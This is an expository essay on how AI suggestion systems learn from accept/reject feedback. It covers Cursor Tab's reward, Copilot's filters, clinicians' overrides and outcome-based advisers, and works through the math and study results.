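The expected reward is positive only when $p$ is above 25%. A suggestion with a 40% chance of being accepted has an expected reward of 0.15, while one with a 10% chance has an expected reward of -0.15, so the model does better by not showing the second one. For any other threshold $t$, the rewards would be $1-t$ for an accepted suggestion and $-t$ for a rejected one.

If the model makes $N$ suggestions and users accept $A$ of them, the total reward is $A-0.25N$. Each suggestion therefore subtracts 0.25 from the total, whether or not the user accepts it. Cursor's actual reward also depends on the size of a suggestion and on jumps to other places in the code.

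The right threshold depends on how much time a suggestion costs and saves. Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues (2024), in *When to Show a Suggestion*, work this out for a programmer who wants to finish as quickly as possible:

$$p^*=\frac{\text{time to read the suggestion}+\text{time waiting for it}}{\text{time to write the code by hand}-\text{time to edit the accepted code}}$$

If a suggestion appears without delay, takes two seconds to read, and saves eight seconds of writing when accepted, it is worth showing when its chance of acceptance is above 2/8, or 25%. This threshold can be lower in ordinary typing. *Sequential Decision-Making for Inline Text Autocomplete* (Chitnis, Yang and Geramifard, 2024) uses a reward with a fixed penalty for looking at a suggestion and a small additional penalty for each character. With the default penalties, a five-character completion is worth showing at a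 10% chance of acceptance. A single threshold for everyone is therefore a compromise between people who read quickly and people who find interruptions disruptive.

### Learning from the current model

Cursor trains Tab with a policy gradient method. Such a method lets the policy act partly at random, then makes well-rewarded actions more likely and badly rewarded ones less likely. Let $\pi_\theta(a\mid s)$ be the probability that a model with parameters $\theta$ takes action $a$ when the user's code is in state $s$. If $J(\theta)$ is the average reward, the policy gradient theorem gives the direction in which to change the parameters:

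$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{s,\;a\sim\pi_\theta}\big[R(s,a)\,\nabla_\theta\ln\pi_\theta(a\mid s)\big]$$

The term $\nabla_\theta\ln\pi_\theta(a\mid s)$ is the direction in which to change the parameters $\theta$ to make the action more likely. Multiplying it by the reward $R$ gives an update that makes accepted suggestions more likely and rejected ones less likely. The formula requires the users' answers but no theory of how they decide.

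A model with one parameter shows the effect. Suppose it makes a certain suggestion with probability $\sigma(\theta)$, starting at $\theta=0$, where the probability is 50%. With a learning rate of 1, an acceptance raises $\theta$ by $0.75\times0.5=0.375$, which raises the probability to 59%. A rejection instead lowers $\theta$ by 0.125, which lowers the probability to 47%. An acceptance changes $\theta$ three times as much as a rejection, so the changes cancel on average when users accept one suggestion in four.

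In this simple version, making no suggestion gives a reward of 0 and leaves the model unchanged, so the model will be slow to adapt when users start to want a kind of suggestion it has almost stopped making.

The symbol $a\sim\pi_\theta$ means that the average covers actions chosen by the current model, which are called on-policy data. After an update, the log contains the previous model's suggestions, so the theorem no longer applies to them directly. If the old model usually offered to rewrite a whole function and the new one offers a one-line fix, a thousand rejected rewrites reveal little about whether users want the fix. Dividing by propensities, as in the previous section, could correct for the change, but the estimates become very noisy when the two models behave differently.

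Cursor instead gives users the updated model and collects new decisions, which takes 1.5 to 2 hours per cycle. It handles 400 million requests a day, so each cycle covers at least 25 million, though many lead to no suggestion. A hospital's advice system could not get nearly that many requests.

### What changed for users

The new Tab makes 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and users accept them at a 28% higher rate. Since $0.79\times1.28\approx1.01$, the number of accepted suggestions barely changed.

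Suppose users accepted 30 of every 100 suggestions from the old model (Cursor did not publish the actual rate). Over the same amount of work, the new model would make 79 suggestions and users would again accept about 30, so rejections would fall from 70 to 49. That is a real improvement if unwanted suggestions disrupt users' work, but readers could easily take a "28% higher accept rate" to mean 28% more help, when users would get about as many suggestions they wanted as before.

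### Filtering with a separate predictor

A simpler approach leaves the completion model unchanged and adds a second model that predicts acceptance. Parth Thakkar (2022), in *copilot internals*, took apart the Copilot extension and found a logistic regression with 11 inputs, including the programming language and whether the user had accepted the previous suggestion. If the score fell below 15%, the extension did not request a suggestion. Code ending in an opening round bracket had a weight of 0.932, and code ending in a closing one had −0.999. With everything else equal, code that scored 30% with an opening bracket would score about 6% with a closing one, so the extension would not request a suggestion. Jackson and colleagues' best guess is that the score predicted acceptance. GitHub (2023) reported that a small model of this kind reduced unwanted suggestions by 4.5%.

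Mozannar and colleagues tested a more elaborate filter. They collected two weeks of Copilot records from 535 Python programmers at Microsoft, covering 4,749 coding sessions and 168,807 suggestions, of which the programmers accepted 33,523. Their filter has two stages. The first uses only the code and the recent session, and if it is confident enough to decide from those alone, Copilot doesn't generate a suggestion. Otherwise Copilot generates one, and the second stage decides whether to show it, using features such as its length and Copilot's own confidence.

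They evaluated the filter by replaying part of the log. A cautious setting hid 25.3% of suggestions, and programmers had rejected 94.7% of those. It also avoided generating 12.9% of suggestions. A stricter setting, which ignored the resources needed to generate suggestions, hid 52.9%, of which programmers had rejected 91.3%. For every 1,000 suggestions in the test data, those figures imply the following:

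| Setting | Shown | Accepted | Acceptance rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 1,000 | 225 | 22.5% |
| Cautious | 747 | 212 | 28% |
| Strict | 471 | 179 | 38% |

Mozannar and colleagues give an acceptance rate of 45.6% for the strict setting and say it is probably too high. It is too high because their formula removes 4.6% of the accepted suggestions, but 4.6% is the share of *all* suggestions that programmers had accepted and the filter hid. The strict filter would have hidden one in five of the suggestions programmers accepted, while making the acceptance rate look much better.

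A filter applied to a fixed log can only remove suggestions. Cursor chose policy gradients so that the model itself would stop producing bad suggestions, and Tab's accepted suggestions held steady. Cursor's result is not directly comparable with a filter's result on a fixed log, however, because live users react to changes. *Control Models for In-IDE Code Completion* (de Moor, Hrynevich and colleagues, 2026) describes a filter at the software company JetBrains that blocked about 20% of requests, yet the number of suggestions generated per user fell by only 13.8%.

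Reinforcement learning does not always beat a fixed confidence threshold, either. Chitnis and colleagues simulated people who never mistyped and always accepted a correct suggestion, and found no evidence that reinforcement learning made them type faster than a threshold did. But their system only chose among a language model's candidate words, while Cursor changes the model that writes the suggestions.

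A company can also get results like Tab's without using acceptance as the reward. GitHub had another language model grade suggestions while training a new version of its model for suggesting edits. In November 2025, it reported that the new version made 24.5% fewer suggestions and had a 26.5% higher acceptance rate.

### One model for all users

Tab learns from all users' decisions together. Its suggestions differ between people because their code differs, but Cursor describes a single model with no separate estimate of each user's preferences. The result shows that training can raise acceptance across a population, but not that the model has learned any individual's preferences.

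Suppose half the users like whole functions and the other half want one line at a time. A group model could raise its acceptance rate without learning which users prefer whole functions, by offering everyone single lines, since those users will often accept single lines too.

Acceptance predictors that use personal information give mixed results. When Mozannar and colleagues let their model recognise individual programmers, its AUC rose from 0.780 to 0.795. (AUC is the chance that the model scores a random accepted suggestion above a random rejected one.) The programmer's activity at the time seemed to matter more. In a smaller data set, 21 programmers labelled their own activity at each suggestion, and adding those labels raised a predictor's accuracy from 61.9% to 83.6%.

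Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Developer Acceptance of AI-Generated Code Suggestions*, analysed 66,329 interactions at a large technology company. The two most important predictors were the developer's recent acceptance ratio and the version of the editor. The ratio distinguishes developers who accept many suggestions from those who accept few, but it doesn't show which suggestions they like.

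Users probably do have individual preferences to learn. De Moor and colleagues examined their filter's mistakes by hand and found that many depended on personal taste. GitHub says some developers found its edit suggestions too eager while others wanted them sooner, and that it is exploring a version that adapts to each person.

### Whether developers would keep accepting useless code

Cursor published no outcome measure with Tab's result, such as whether the accepted code stayed in the file, passed its tests or saved any time. Defenders of acceptance can reply that developers have to work with the code they accept, so if Tab's suggestions kept breaking their programs, they would accept fewer and the reward would fall. *Sea Change in Software Development* (2023), a GitHub-linked study, similarly takes a rise in acceptance of Copilot's suggestions over several months as evidence that developers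 trusted the tool more after seeing its results.

The reply is convincing for faults that show up quickly, such as code that will not run, but weaker for a security hole that somebody else finds a year later. By then the model has already received the 0.75 reward, and the developer may not connect the problem with the suggestion. Acceptance could also rise because developers get into the habit of pressing Tab. Trials that measure programmers' productivity, covered in a later section, test the reply more directly.

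A higher acceptance rate can mean less help, even when the suggested code works. Mozannar and colleagues took correct solutions to 164 programming problems and used a model that predicts acceptance to choose how much of each solution to show. Once the prompt included at least one line of code, the length with the highest predicted acceptance was within the first fifth of the solution for more than 60 problems, and for at least 40 it was just the first token (a word or fragment of one). A short piece is less likely to contain something the programmer dislikes. According to GitHub's *The road to better completions*, the company originally optimised Copilot for the highest possible acceptance rate, then realised that this could favour large numbers of short, simple suggestions. It now also counts the characters that users accept and keep.

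Other companies' trials show why a second measure is useful. JetBrains' filters raised acceptance rates by 33% to 48% in three programming languages, while the share of code written by completion fell by 10% to 14%. Those falls were not statistically significant, but a much larger trial of the filter that blocks requests found a significant fall of 2.4%. *Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub Copilot* (2026), from Microsoft, reports a trial in which a new model left the number of accepted suggestions roughly unchanged, but the number of accepted characters that users still kept 30 seconds later fell by 13%.

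Microsoft still uses accept and reject decisions in training, but less directly. A language model grades each suggestion, and the grade serves as the reward. The team revised the model's grading instructions over 24 rounds so that its grades would better match records of what users had accepted and dismissed. The grades can also reflect correctness and relevance, although noise in the records can still distort them.

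Some of that noise comes from timing. *Optimizing LLM Code Suggestions* (2025) describes a tool whose users accepted 4.9% of suggestions that appeared immediately, 15.4% with a fixed delay, and 18.6% with a delay that adapted to each user's responses. The three phases ran one after another, so other things may have changed too, but many of the early rejections were probably due to the timing, not the code.

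## The view that each decision must be interpreted

People also reject good advice for reasons other than bad timing. The second view of acceptance is that a system can learn from a yes or no only if it has some account of why the person gave it. Singh and colleagues make the fullest case for this in their April 2026 paper on clinicians' overrides, which are decisions to reject or depart from a system's recommendation. Clinicians override between 46% and 96% of medication alerts, depending on the study. Most of the medical literature treats this as a failure, but Singh and colleagues regard overrides as the most valuable data a clinical system collects.

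### Five reasons for an override

They distinguish five types, each of which should change a different part of the system.

| Type | Why the clinician departs from the advice | What to update | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Context | They know something about the patient that the software does not | The description of the patient | The patient admits to not taking their tablets |
| Judgment | They have the same information and disagree | The estimated value of the treatment | An experienced doctor rejects a heart drug because of a high potassium reading |
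| Workflow | They agree but lack the time, staff or tools | Nothing | There is no time to counsel the patient until next week |
| Protocol | A local rule takes priority | The description of the workplace | The clinic requires a cardiologist's approval |
| Capability | They lack the skill or confidence to carry out the advice | The estimate of the clinician's skill | A nurse practitioner who has never started the drug refers the patient |

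Only a judgment override is evidence that the treatment itself is worse than the software estimated. A system that treated all five overrides alike would lower its estimate of the drug every time. In the first example, the system should instead add a field for missed tablets, so that it could learn to advise differently for patients who miss them and keep recommending the drug to everyone else.

People sometimes accept only part of a recommendation. In *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate*, Sivaraman, Bukowski and colleagues (2023) watched 24 intensive-care clinicians use software that recommended treatment for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Each recommendation combined a dose of intravenous fluid with a dose of a drug that raises blood pressure. Some clinicians ignored the advice throughout, some took at least part of it every time, and some accepted or rejected each recommendation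 as a whole. Others "negotiated", following one part while changing or delaying another. If a clinician gives the recommended drug but holds back the fluid, a log with a single yes-or-no field will record one of those two choices incorrectly.

### Three clinicians and one drug

Singh and colleagues' main example is a 67-year-old with heart failure. The software recommends that a primary care clinician start the patient on an SGLT2 inhibitor, a type of drug that lowers the risk of hospitalization for heart failure by about 26%. Clinician A, an experienced doctor, checks the patient's kidney function and potassium and accepts. Clinician B, a nurse practitioner two years out of training, knows that guidelines recommend the drug but has never started a patient on it without help, so he refers the patient to a cardiologist. Clinician C is also new to the job and accepts, as she does with 95% of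 recommendations.

The log contains two acceptances and one rejection, but only A's answer provides much information about the drug. B's answer shows where he stops being confident, and C's provides almost no information.

Payment incentives make these decisions harder still to interpret. Where insurers pay for each service, a referral adds billable visits, and nobody loses income when treatment starts late. An experienced doctor in such a clinic may refer every patient out of habit. Singh and colleagues therefore include the payment contract in their model and separate skill in carrying out a treatment from the tendency to choose what is best for the patient.

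### Weighting decisions by capability

In Singh and colleagues' version of the acceptance model, the reliability parameter $\beta$ depends on the clinician's capability:

$$\beta(\kappa)=\beta_0+\beta_1\kappa$$

Here $\kappa$ ranges from 0 to 1. Each clinician has a separate value for each area of medicine, and these values can change over time. The constant $\beta_0$ is positive, so even the least capable clinician's decisions carry some weight, and $\beta_1$ sets how much weight capability adds.

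Suppose $\beta_0=0.5$ and $\beta_1=2$. A clinician with $\kappa=0.9$ then has a $\beta$ of 2.3, and one with $\kappa=0.2$ has a $\beta$ of 0.9. If the drug is 1 unit better than a referral, the predicted probability of accepting it is 91% for the first clinician and 71% for the second. A rejection from the second is less surprising, so it should change the estimate of the drug's value less.

Nobody gives the system these capability scores, so it has to learn them from the same decisions. It trains two models in turn:

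1. It holds the reward model fixed (the model that estimates how good each treatment is for a given patient) and scores each clinician by how well that model predicts their decisions. A clinician whose decisions it predicts well gets a high $\kappa$.
2. It holds the capability scores fixed and refits the reward model, with each decision counting in proportion to $\beta(\kappa)$.
3. It repeats both steps, since a better reward model should give better capability scores, and the reverse.

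The system can also use the scores to decide which clinicians need extra help. Clinician B would get the same recommendation as before, but with a note that the patient's kidney function and potassium are in range, a starting dose, and a reminder to repeat the blood tests on day 14. As he gains experience with the drug, his score rises and the system gives him less extra help.

### Suppression bias

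Singh and colleagues most want to avoid suppression bias, the loss of correct but difficult recommendations because users keep rejecting them. They imagine 50 primary care doctors, 35 of whom reject the heart drug because they are unsure how to start it. A system that counts every decision equally learns that a referral is better and stops recommending the drug. Treatments that are hard to carry out are most at risk, and they are also where advice could help most.

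Capability weighting is supposed to prevent suppression bias, but whether it does depends on the numbers. Suppose the 35 doctors who reject the drug have a $\kappa$ of 0.2, as in the paper, and the 15 who accept it have 0.9. With $\beta_0=0.5$ and $\beta_1=2$, the rejections have a total weight of 31.5 and the acceptances 34.5, so the system narrowly learns that the drug is better. With $\beta_0=1$ and the same $\beta_1$, the totals are 49 and 42, and the system suppresses the drug. In this example, $\beta_1$ has to be more than about three times $\beta_0$. (If $\beta$ also enters the acceptance probability during the fit, it counts twice, and $\beta_1$ need only be about 0.9 times $\beta_0$.) Singh and colleagues call their method "robust to suppression bias by construction", but this claim is too strong because someone still has to choose these constants well.

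A more basic problem with the formula is that even the lowest $\beta$ only brings acceptance of a better treatment down to 50%. Yet in Singh and colleagues' own illustration, experienced doctors override the drug 15% of the time, mid-career nurse practitioners 55% and early-career ones 80%. If the drug is better for these patients, the formula can't produce the last two figures with any positive $\beta$. Clinicians who lack a skill consistently avoid the task instead of choosing at random.

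One repair would be to subtract a difficulty term, $d$, that depends on the clinician:

$$P(\text{accept})=\sigma\big(\beta\,[\,u(s,r)-u(s,\text{default})-d(\kappa)\,]\big)$$

If $\beta=1$ and a drug is better by 2, a $d$ of about 0.3 gives the experienced doctors' 15% override rate, and a $d$ of about 3.4 gives the 80% rate. But decisions alone determine only the difference between the drug's advantage and $d$, so a treatment that every clinician finds difficult looks the same in the log as a poor one. Singh and colleagues acknowledge a version of this limit when they say their method needs clinicians of varied ability.

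### Telling the types apart

Clinicians don't label their overrides, so the system has to infer the type of each one. Singh and colleagues suggest four clues. A small change to the advice, such as another drug of the same class, points to context or judgment, while a completely different plan points to protocol or capability. A clinician who rejects everything in one area probably lacks confidence there. If 85% of highly capable colleagues accept what this clinician rejects, capability is again the more likely cause. The fourth clue is a reason given by the clinician, which has to take only one or two clicks to enter because a clinician who sees dozens of recommendations an hour can't spend ten seconds on each.

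These clues are least helpful for telling a lack of skill from a sound objection, which is the distinction that matters most. If the junior nurse practitioners saw frailer patients than the doctors do, and had noticed that these patients do badly on the drug, they would often reject it and refer patients instead. They would then differ from their senior colleagues, just as Clinician B does, and the system would discount their decisions and might send them a checklist.

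The alternating training can also reinforce a mistake. Singh and colleagues plan to weight all overrides equally for the first four to eight weeks. With 35 rejections out of 50, a reward model fitted to those data would predict a 70% chance of rejection. The 35 doctors who rejected the drug would then be easier to predict than the 15 who accepted it, so they would be scored as more capable, and the next round of training would give their decisions more weight. Decisions about other treatments might correct this. Starting scores based on credentials and experience, which the paper recommends, might also help, but then much of the correction would come from the credentials rather than the overrides.

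Clinician C is a problem for the same reason. The system recommends whatever its reward model ranks highest, so a clinician who accepts 95% of recommendations almost always agrees with that model, and step 1 could rate her among the most capable. Singh and colleagues want to watch for people whose answers hardly vary, but they acknowledge that only patients' outcomes can show whether such a person is choosing well.

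They would also check the finished reward model against those results, and start again if the treatments it preferred were associated with worse outcomes. This comparison is hard to do well, because clinicians may refer sicker patients, who would do worse under any plan. Checking against results also brings the method close to the third view, that outcomes should decide.

The paper does not test whether any of this works. Every author lists an affiliation with Altitude, which has a commercial interest in the answer, and the ideas came from a single live deployment under contracts that pay for good outcomes. The paper also concludes that such contracts are necessary for learning well from overrides. The 35 doctors and the three override rates are illustrations, and the paper reports that validation is under way. Software has not yet been shown to sort overrides accurately enough to do better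 than counting them all as dislikes, and asking more clinicians for a reason might achieve much of the benefit.

### People who act against their own preferences

Acceptances also need interpreting, since people sometimes take things they would rather not have taken. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) gives the example of a party guest who absent-mindedly eats a whole bowl of crisps. A host who concludes that the guest loves crisps will refill the bowl, but the guest may want someone to take it away.

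Their model describes a person scrolling through a feed as two decision-makers. "System 2" thinks ahead, and the model takes its preferences as what the person really wants. "System 1" reacts to the item in front of it, and whenever an item appeals to it, the person moves on to the next one before System 2 can decide to leave. Four numbers describe the situation:

- $v$ is the average value of an item to System 2.
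- $W$ is the value of whatever else the person could do with the time.
- $q$ is the chance, after each item, that System 2 still wants more.
- $p$ is the chance that an item hooks System 1, which Kleinberg and colleagues call its "moreishness".

A visit has two phases. In the first, System 2 is getting something out of the feed. This lasts $1/(1-q)$ items on average, each with a net benefit of $v-W$. In the second phase System 2 has had enough but System 1 keeps going, for $p/(1-p)$ items on average, and each of those wastes time worth $W$. Adding the phases together gives

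$$\text{items viewed}=\frac{1}{1-q}+\frac{p}{1-p}$$

$$\text{net benefit}=\frac{v-W}{1-q}-\frac{pW}{1-p}$$

System 2 also decides whether to open the feed at all, and stays away if the expected benefit is negative. With $v=1.5$, $W=1$ and $q=0.8$, making the content more moreish has this effect:

| Moreishness ($p$) | Items viewed | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 2.5 |
| 0.5 | 6 | 1.5 |
| 0.7 | 7.3 | 0.2 |
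| 0.75 | 0 (the person quits) | 0 |

As content becomes more moreish, the company sees use rise steadily and then collapse. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that, when only moreishness changes, the content that produces the longest visits gives the person no net benefit.

Better content can produce the same early rise. If $p$ stays at 0 and $q$ rises from 0.8 to 0.83, visits also lengthen from five items to six, but the benefit increases from 2.5 to 3. A company that sees only the length of visits can't distinguish this case from the one in the second row of the table, even if it wants to make people happy.

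Moreishness is not always bad either, because tempting items may also be more enjoyable. Suppose each item's value rises with moreishness, so that $v=1.5+0.8p$. The benefit then peaks at 3.5, when $p=0.5$ and visits last six items. If a company increased moreishness until visits were as long as possible, they would last almost eleven items and the benefit would be zero.

People who understand this can try to retrain the feed by rejecting recommendations that tempt them. *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (2025) calculates how often they must do so, using the example of someone who wants calm music while working. Suppose a tempting song keeps them listening for ten tracks and a calm one for four, and the service is designed to maximise listening. If they always accept the calm song, they have to refuse the tempting one more than 60% of the time before offering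 calm music leads to more listening. Each time they refuse, they give up the enjoyment they would have had. A rejection may therefore be an attempt to change future recommendations, even if the person would quite like the song.

Only part of this applies to professional work. A doctor's list of patients limits how many recommendations there are to accept, so there is no obvious equivalent of an endless visit. Staff often can't stop using their employer's software, so the company loses the warning that a sudden collapse in use would give. In the model, benefit is what the person would want on reflection, but a doctor can reflect carefully and still choose badly for the patient.

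But people in any job can accept a recommendation quickly, without thinking it through. Clinician C may be doing this, and so may a programmer who presses Tab out of habit. Kleinberg and colleagues' result is mathematical and uses no data on experts, so it doesn't show how often this happens. Researchers could test this by showing experts a sample of their accepted recommendations a week later and asking whether they would accept them again.

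### Asking people directly

If behaviour is hard to interpret, a system could ask people what they want. The traditional objection is that few people answer. Meta (2022) said that the "Show more" and "Show less" buttons on Facebook gave its models far fewer examples to learn from than likes and other interactions, which numbered in the billions.

Language models have made detailed feedback easier to give. Hutchinson (2026) reported in *Facebook adds plain language algorithm controls* that in October 2026 Facebook began letting people add or remove interests by typing to a chatbot. A request such as "keep my local newspaper, but fewer disaster videos" would be hard to express by clicking, because it separates the source from the subject.

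That example comes from *You've Changed. Shouldn't Your Algorithm?* (Trattner, 2026). Trattner, who studies news recommenders, thinks these controls are still too weak. He describes someone who spends two weeks reading about an illness because a friend is being tested for it. The friend turns out to be fine, but the feed keeps showing stories about the illness. Trattner asks why last month's behaviour should count for more than today's deliberate request. According to Meta, Facebook combines written instructions with its existing signals, so a request doesn't simply override them.

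Suppose a feed has shown someone 80 videos about an illness and they watched 60, or 75%. They then ask to see no more of these videos. If the system counts the request as 20 further rejections, its estimate of the chance that they will watch one drops only to 60%, which may still be higher than for most other topics. A rule that blocks the topic would work at once, but it would also stop the system from detecting if the person's interest returned.

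Trattner proposes telling people how long a pause or removal will last and keeping to that period even if they click on a related article in the meantime, while letting a milder "show less" adapt to later behaviour. Meta has mostly chosen short periods. On Threads, its text-based social network, written requests last three days, according to PPC Land's *Meta lets Threads users boss the algorithm around for three days*. On Facebook, a newly added interest gets extra weight for a limited time, according to Hutchinson (2026), *Meta publishes explainer on Your Algorithm controls*. A short limit suits somebody following a football tournament but not somebody who never wants to see the illness again.

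Instructions are useful in expert work because they can identify what type of override a rejection was. "This clinic needs a cardiologist's approval" indicates a protocol override, and the system can apply the rule to every later patient. Other reasons that experts give are less trustworthy. A nurse practitioner may not want to tell a system that reports to supervisors, as Singh and colleagues' would, that he doesn't feel able to start a common drug. An expert's instruction can also be mistaken, and a system that applied it without checking it would repeat the mistake in every similar case.

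### Preferences people do not have yet

Asking fails in a different way when the person has no answer. *Beyond expert users* (Saracay, Schmidt and Guestrin, 2026) gives the example of a new hiker buying boots. The hiker can't say how deep the tread should be because they don't know that tread depth affects which ground is safe to walk on. If they then reject a pair, the rejection contains no information about tread.

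Saracay and colleagues sort a product's features by what a person needs before they can form a preference. For some features, such as price, the person only needs to be asked. For others, they need to see examples, and for a third group they need an explanation, such as how two fabrics differ. The same feature can fall into different groups for different people.

They tested this on 25 people who imagined shopping for a sweater. Each person answered questions about ten features, and could state a preference right away or first ask for examples or an explanation. All 25 asked for help with at least one feature, and 44% asked for both kinds. People stated a preference in 85% of cases after seeing examples and in 75% after getting an explanation.

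Those figures probably overstate how well the method works. The study counted any written answer as a preference and had no comparison group that was simply asked a second time. It also didn't check whether participants still held those preferences later or liked a sweater chosen to match them. It does show that questions alone would have missed something for every participant.

The second experiment tested whether AI agents give this kind of help. A simulated shopper had a particular item in mind from a catalogue of clothes, films or books, but at first knew only a few of their own preferences. The agent could talk to the shopper for up to five turns, asking questions, showing examples or explaining features. It then recommended five items, and succeeded only if the shopper picked the right one. None of the five models succeeded more than 56% of the time in any of the three catalogues. Claude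 Sonnet 4.6 found the right item 94.3% of the time when it had the full list of preferences at the start, but after a conversation, the shopper picked that item only 27.6% of the time. GPT-5.2 typically asked nine clarifying questions, which is a good strategy only if the shopper already knows the answers.

Newer models may do better, but the size of the gap suggests that finding items wasn't the main difficulty. Some shoppers were shown the right item but didn't recognise it, either because the agent had described it badly or because they had never learned which features mattered to them. An accept/reject log would have recorded their rejection as a dislike.

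Clinician B's checklist works on the same principle, since it gives him the information he needs to judge the drug before the system records his answer. His next rejection would then be better evidence about the drug than his first. But an explanation can also persuade a clinician, so a one-sided checklist could raise acceptance as much as a balanced one. Saracay and colleagues' simulation doesn't capture this risk, because the item each shopper wants is fixed before the conversation starts and the agent can only help the shopper discover it.

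## The view that outcomes should decide

An explanation that persuades a clinician to start a drug helps only if the drug is right for the patient. The third view therefore holds that an AI adviser should be trained on the quality of the final decision. The adviser still has to predict acceptance, because rejected advice doesn't change the decision, but it gets no reward for acceptance itself.

Wolczynski, Saar-Tsechansky and Wang make the main case for this view in *The Value of AI Advice*. They consider experts who judge a case alone, then see the software's advice, and then decide. Some chest X-ray software already works in this order.

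### When to contradict an expert

Advice that arrives after an expert has made a judgment can improve the decision only by contradicting that judgment. If a cardiologist thinks a patient has heart disease and the software gives the same diagnosis, the result is the same as without the software. A system rewarded for every acceptance could get most of its reward from cases like this. But contradicting experts takes up their time, since they have to work out which judgment is right.

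Wolczynski and colleagues put both considerations into one expected loss, which training tries to reduce:

$$L=p_a\,V(y,\hat y)+(1-p_a)\,V(y,h)+\alpha\,[\hat y\neq h]$$

Here $y$ is the correct answer, $h$ is the expert's first judgment and $\hat y$ is the advice. $V$ is the harm done by a final decision, and $p_a$ is the chance that this expert accepts advice that contradicts them. The last bracket is 1 when the advice contradicts the expert and 0 otherwise, so $\alpha$ is the penalty for one disagreement. The system can also give no advice, which leaves the loss at $V(y,h)$.

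For a yes-or-no decision in which any error costs 1, this reduces to a simple rule. Suppose the expert and the software disagree, and the software is right with probability $q$. Silence has an expected loss of $q$, and advice has an expected loss of $p_a(1-q)+(1-p_a)q+\alpha$. Advice is therefore worth giving when

$$p_a(2q-1)>\alpha$$

If ten disagreements are as bad as one wrong decision, $\alpha$ is 0.1. Advice that is 90% likely to be right is then worth giving to anyone with more than a 12.5% chance of accepting it, while advice that is 60% likely to be right needs a 50% chance. When advice is more likely to be wrong than right, a higher chance of acceptance makes it more harmful. By contrast, under the illustrative reward for Cursor's Tab, a 40% chance of acceptance would justify a suggestion regardless of the code's quality.

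To estimate $p_a$, the system needs accept/reject feedback from the individual expert. The expert works through practice cases with known answers, where mistakes harm nobody. In each case, the expert gives a judgment and a confidence level, sees the software's advice and its confidence level, and then accepts or rejects the advice. A model fitted to these responses predicts acceptance from the two confidence levels. The feedback trains only this model, and the known answers determine which advice is good.

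The prototype, TeamRules, gives its advice as if-then rules. It starts with no rules, so the expert decides everything, and then repeatedly adds, drops or replaces a rule, mostly keeping changes that lower the loss. Because the loss includes the expert's mistakes, two doctors who see the same patients can get different rules.

### Results with simulated experts

Wolczynski and colleagues tested TeamRules on public data about heart disease, loan applications and employees leaving their jobs (the last set is fictional). They simulated two kinds of expert. One was right 60% of the time on cases that are easy for a model and 100% of the time on the rest. The other was right 60% of the time for one group of people and 95% of the time for everyone else. They compared TeamRules with a conventional adviser, trained for accuracy alone, that gives an opinion on every case.

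A more accurate adviser was not always more useful. In one heart disease test, the expert alone was right 83% of the time and the conventional model 78%. The model's advice made the final decisions worse even when there was no penalty for disagreements. TeamRules used the same kind of model, but it either improved the decisions or avoided making them worse. In other tests, the conventional model was more accurate than the expert but could still make the overall results worse when they included a penalty for disagreements.

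Another test simulated a cardiologist who diagnosed 90% of men and 60% of women correctly but was 97.5% confident in every diagnosis. Of the diagnoses that TeamRules contradicted, 65% were of women, although most of the patients were men. The cardiologist was nearly twice as likely to accept advice about women from TeamRules as from the conventional adviser.

The most revealing test treated a missed case of heart disease as three times as bad as a false alarm, with no penalty for disagreements. The reported results imply that, for every 1,000 patients, TeamRules led the expert to miss about 73 fewer cases and raise 94 more false alarms. The conventional adviser led to 27 fewer missed cases and 79 more false alarms, which nearly cancel out under the three-to-one weighting. TeamRules increased the total number of errors by 18%, and the conventional adviser increased it by 41%. The benefit of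 TeamRules therefore depends on someone's choice to weight errors three to one.

TeamRules also displays too much confidence when it contradicts the expert. In this test its displayed confidence in such advice averaged 87%, but only 35% of the advice was right. Advice to diagnose the disease was still worth following, because a missed case counted three times as much as a false diagnosis, which made it better to diagnose anyone with more than a 25% chance of having the disease. The displayed figure is a rule's accuracy on all the training cases it covers, including those where the expert would have agreed. But an expert's disagreement is evidence that the rule is wrong. If a rule is right 80% of the time, an expert is right 90% of the time and their errors are independent, the rule is right in only 31% of their disagreements. Some of the simulated acceptances may therefore have depended on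 overstated confidence.

The experts in these experiments were all simulated. They accepted or rejected advice according to a formula that earlier researchers had checked against real people's behaviour. TeamRules learned to predict their answers with an AUC above 0.9, compared with 0.795 for Mozannar and colleagues' model of real programmers. When Wolczynski and colleagues made the acceptance predictions less accurate, the benefit shrank, and in some settings the expert would have done better alone. Their safeguard is to test each adviser with its expert on practice cases and not to use the adviser if the results get worse.

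### Learning which kind of help works

A system can also learn from outcomes without predicting acceptance. In *Learning Personalized Decision Support Policies*, Bhatt, Chen and colleagues (2023) describe Modiste, a tool that chooses what help, if any, to show a person. It might show a model's prediction or the views of several other people.

Modiste treats this as a bandit problem in which each form of help is an option. If $r_A(x)$ is the chance that this person answers question $x$ wrongly with help $A$, the best policy is

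$$\pi^*(x)=\arg\min_A r_A(x)$$

Modiste starts by assuming a 50% error rate for everything. One version then uses LinUCB, the method designed for Yahoo's front page. The other finds the most similar questions the person has already answered and averages the person's errors on them. If someone got three out of four similar questions wrong alone and one out of four wrong with the model's prediction, Modiste will usually show the prediction. Both versions make some allowance for uncertainty, so that they try each form of help.

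The only feedback Modiste needs is whether the final answer was right. Someone who ignores good predictions and someone who follows bad ones may both do better without predictions, and Modiste can hide them from both people without identifying the reason.

Bhatt and colleagues tested it on 80 people recruited online. Thirty of them identified animals in 100 pictures. The researchers deliberately corrupted some pictures so that the model was reliable for some animals and the consensus of other people was reliable for others. The version based on similar questions led to significantly fewer errors in the last ten pictures than any alternative, including a policy learned from other users. The test favoured personalisation, because the researchers built in the differences it needs. Each method also had only five participants.

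The other 50 people answered 60 questions on mathematics, biology, computer science and US foreign policy, with or without a language model's answer. Both versions of Modiste beat people working alone, but on average they did no better than always showing the model's answer, because most participants were better off with it. The main exception was mathematics, where the model was weak, and Modiste often learned to hide the model's answers from people who were good at the subject. The model dated from 2022, and a current one would get nearly all of these questions right, which would leave even less to personalise.

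Simulations based on 20 other participants show the same pattern. For people who needed help in some subjects but not others, Modiste's error rate on these questions was 5 percentage points above the best possible, compared with 12 for a single policy used for everyone. Personalizing the help could not improve results for people who did equally well with every form of it.

### Harvard's adaptive adviser

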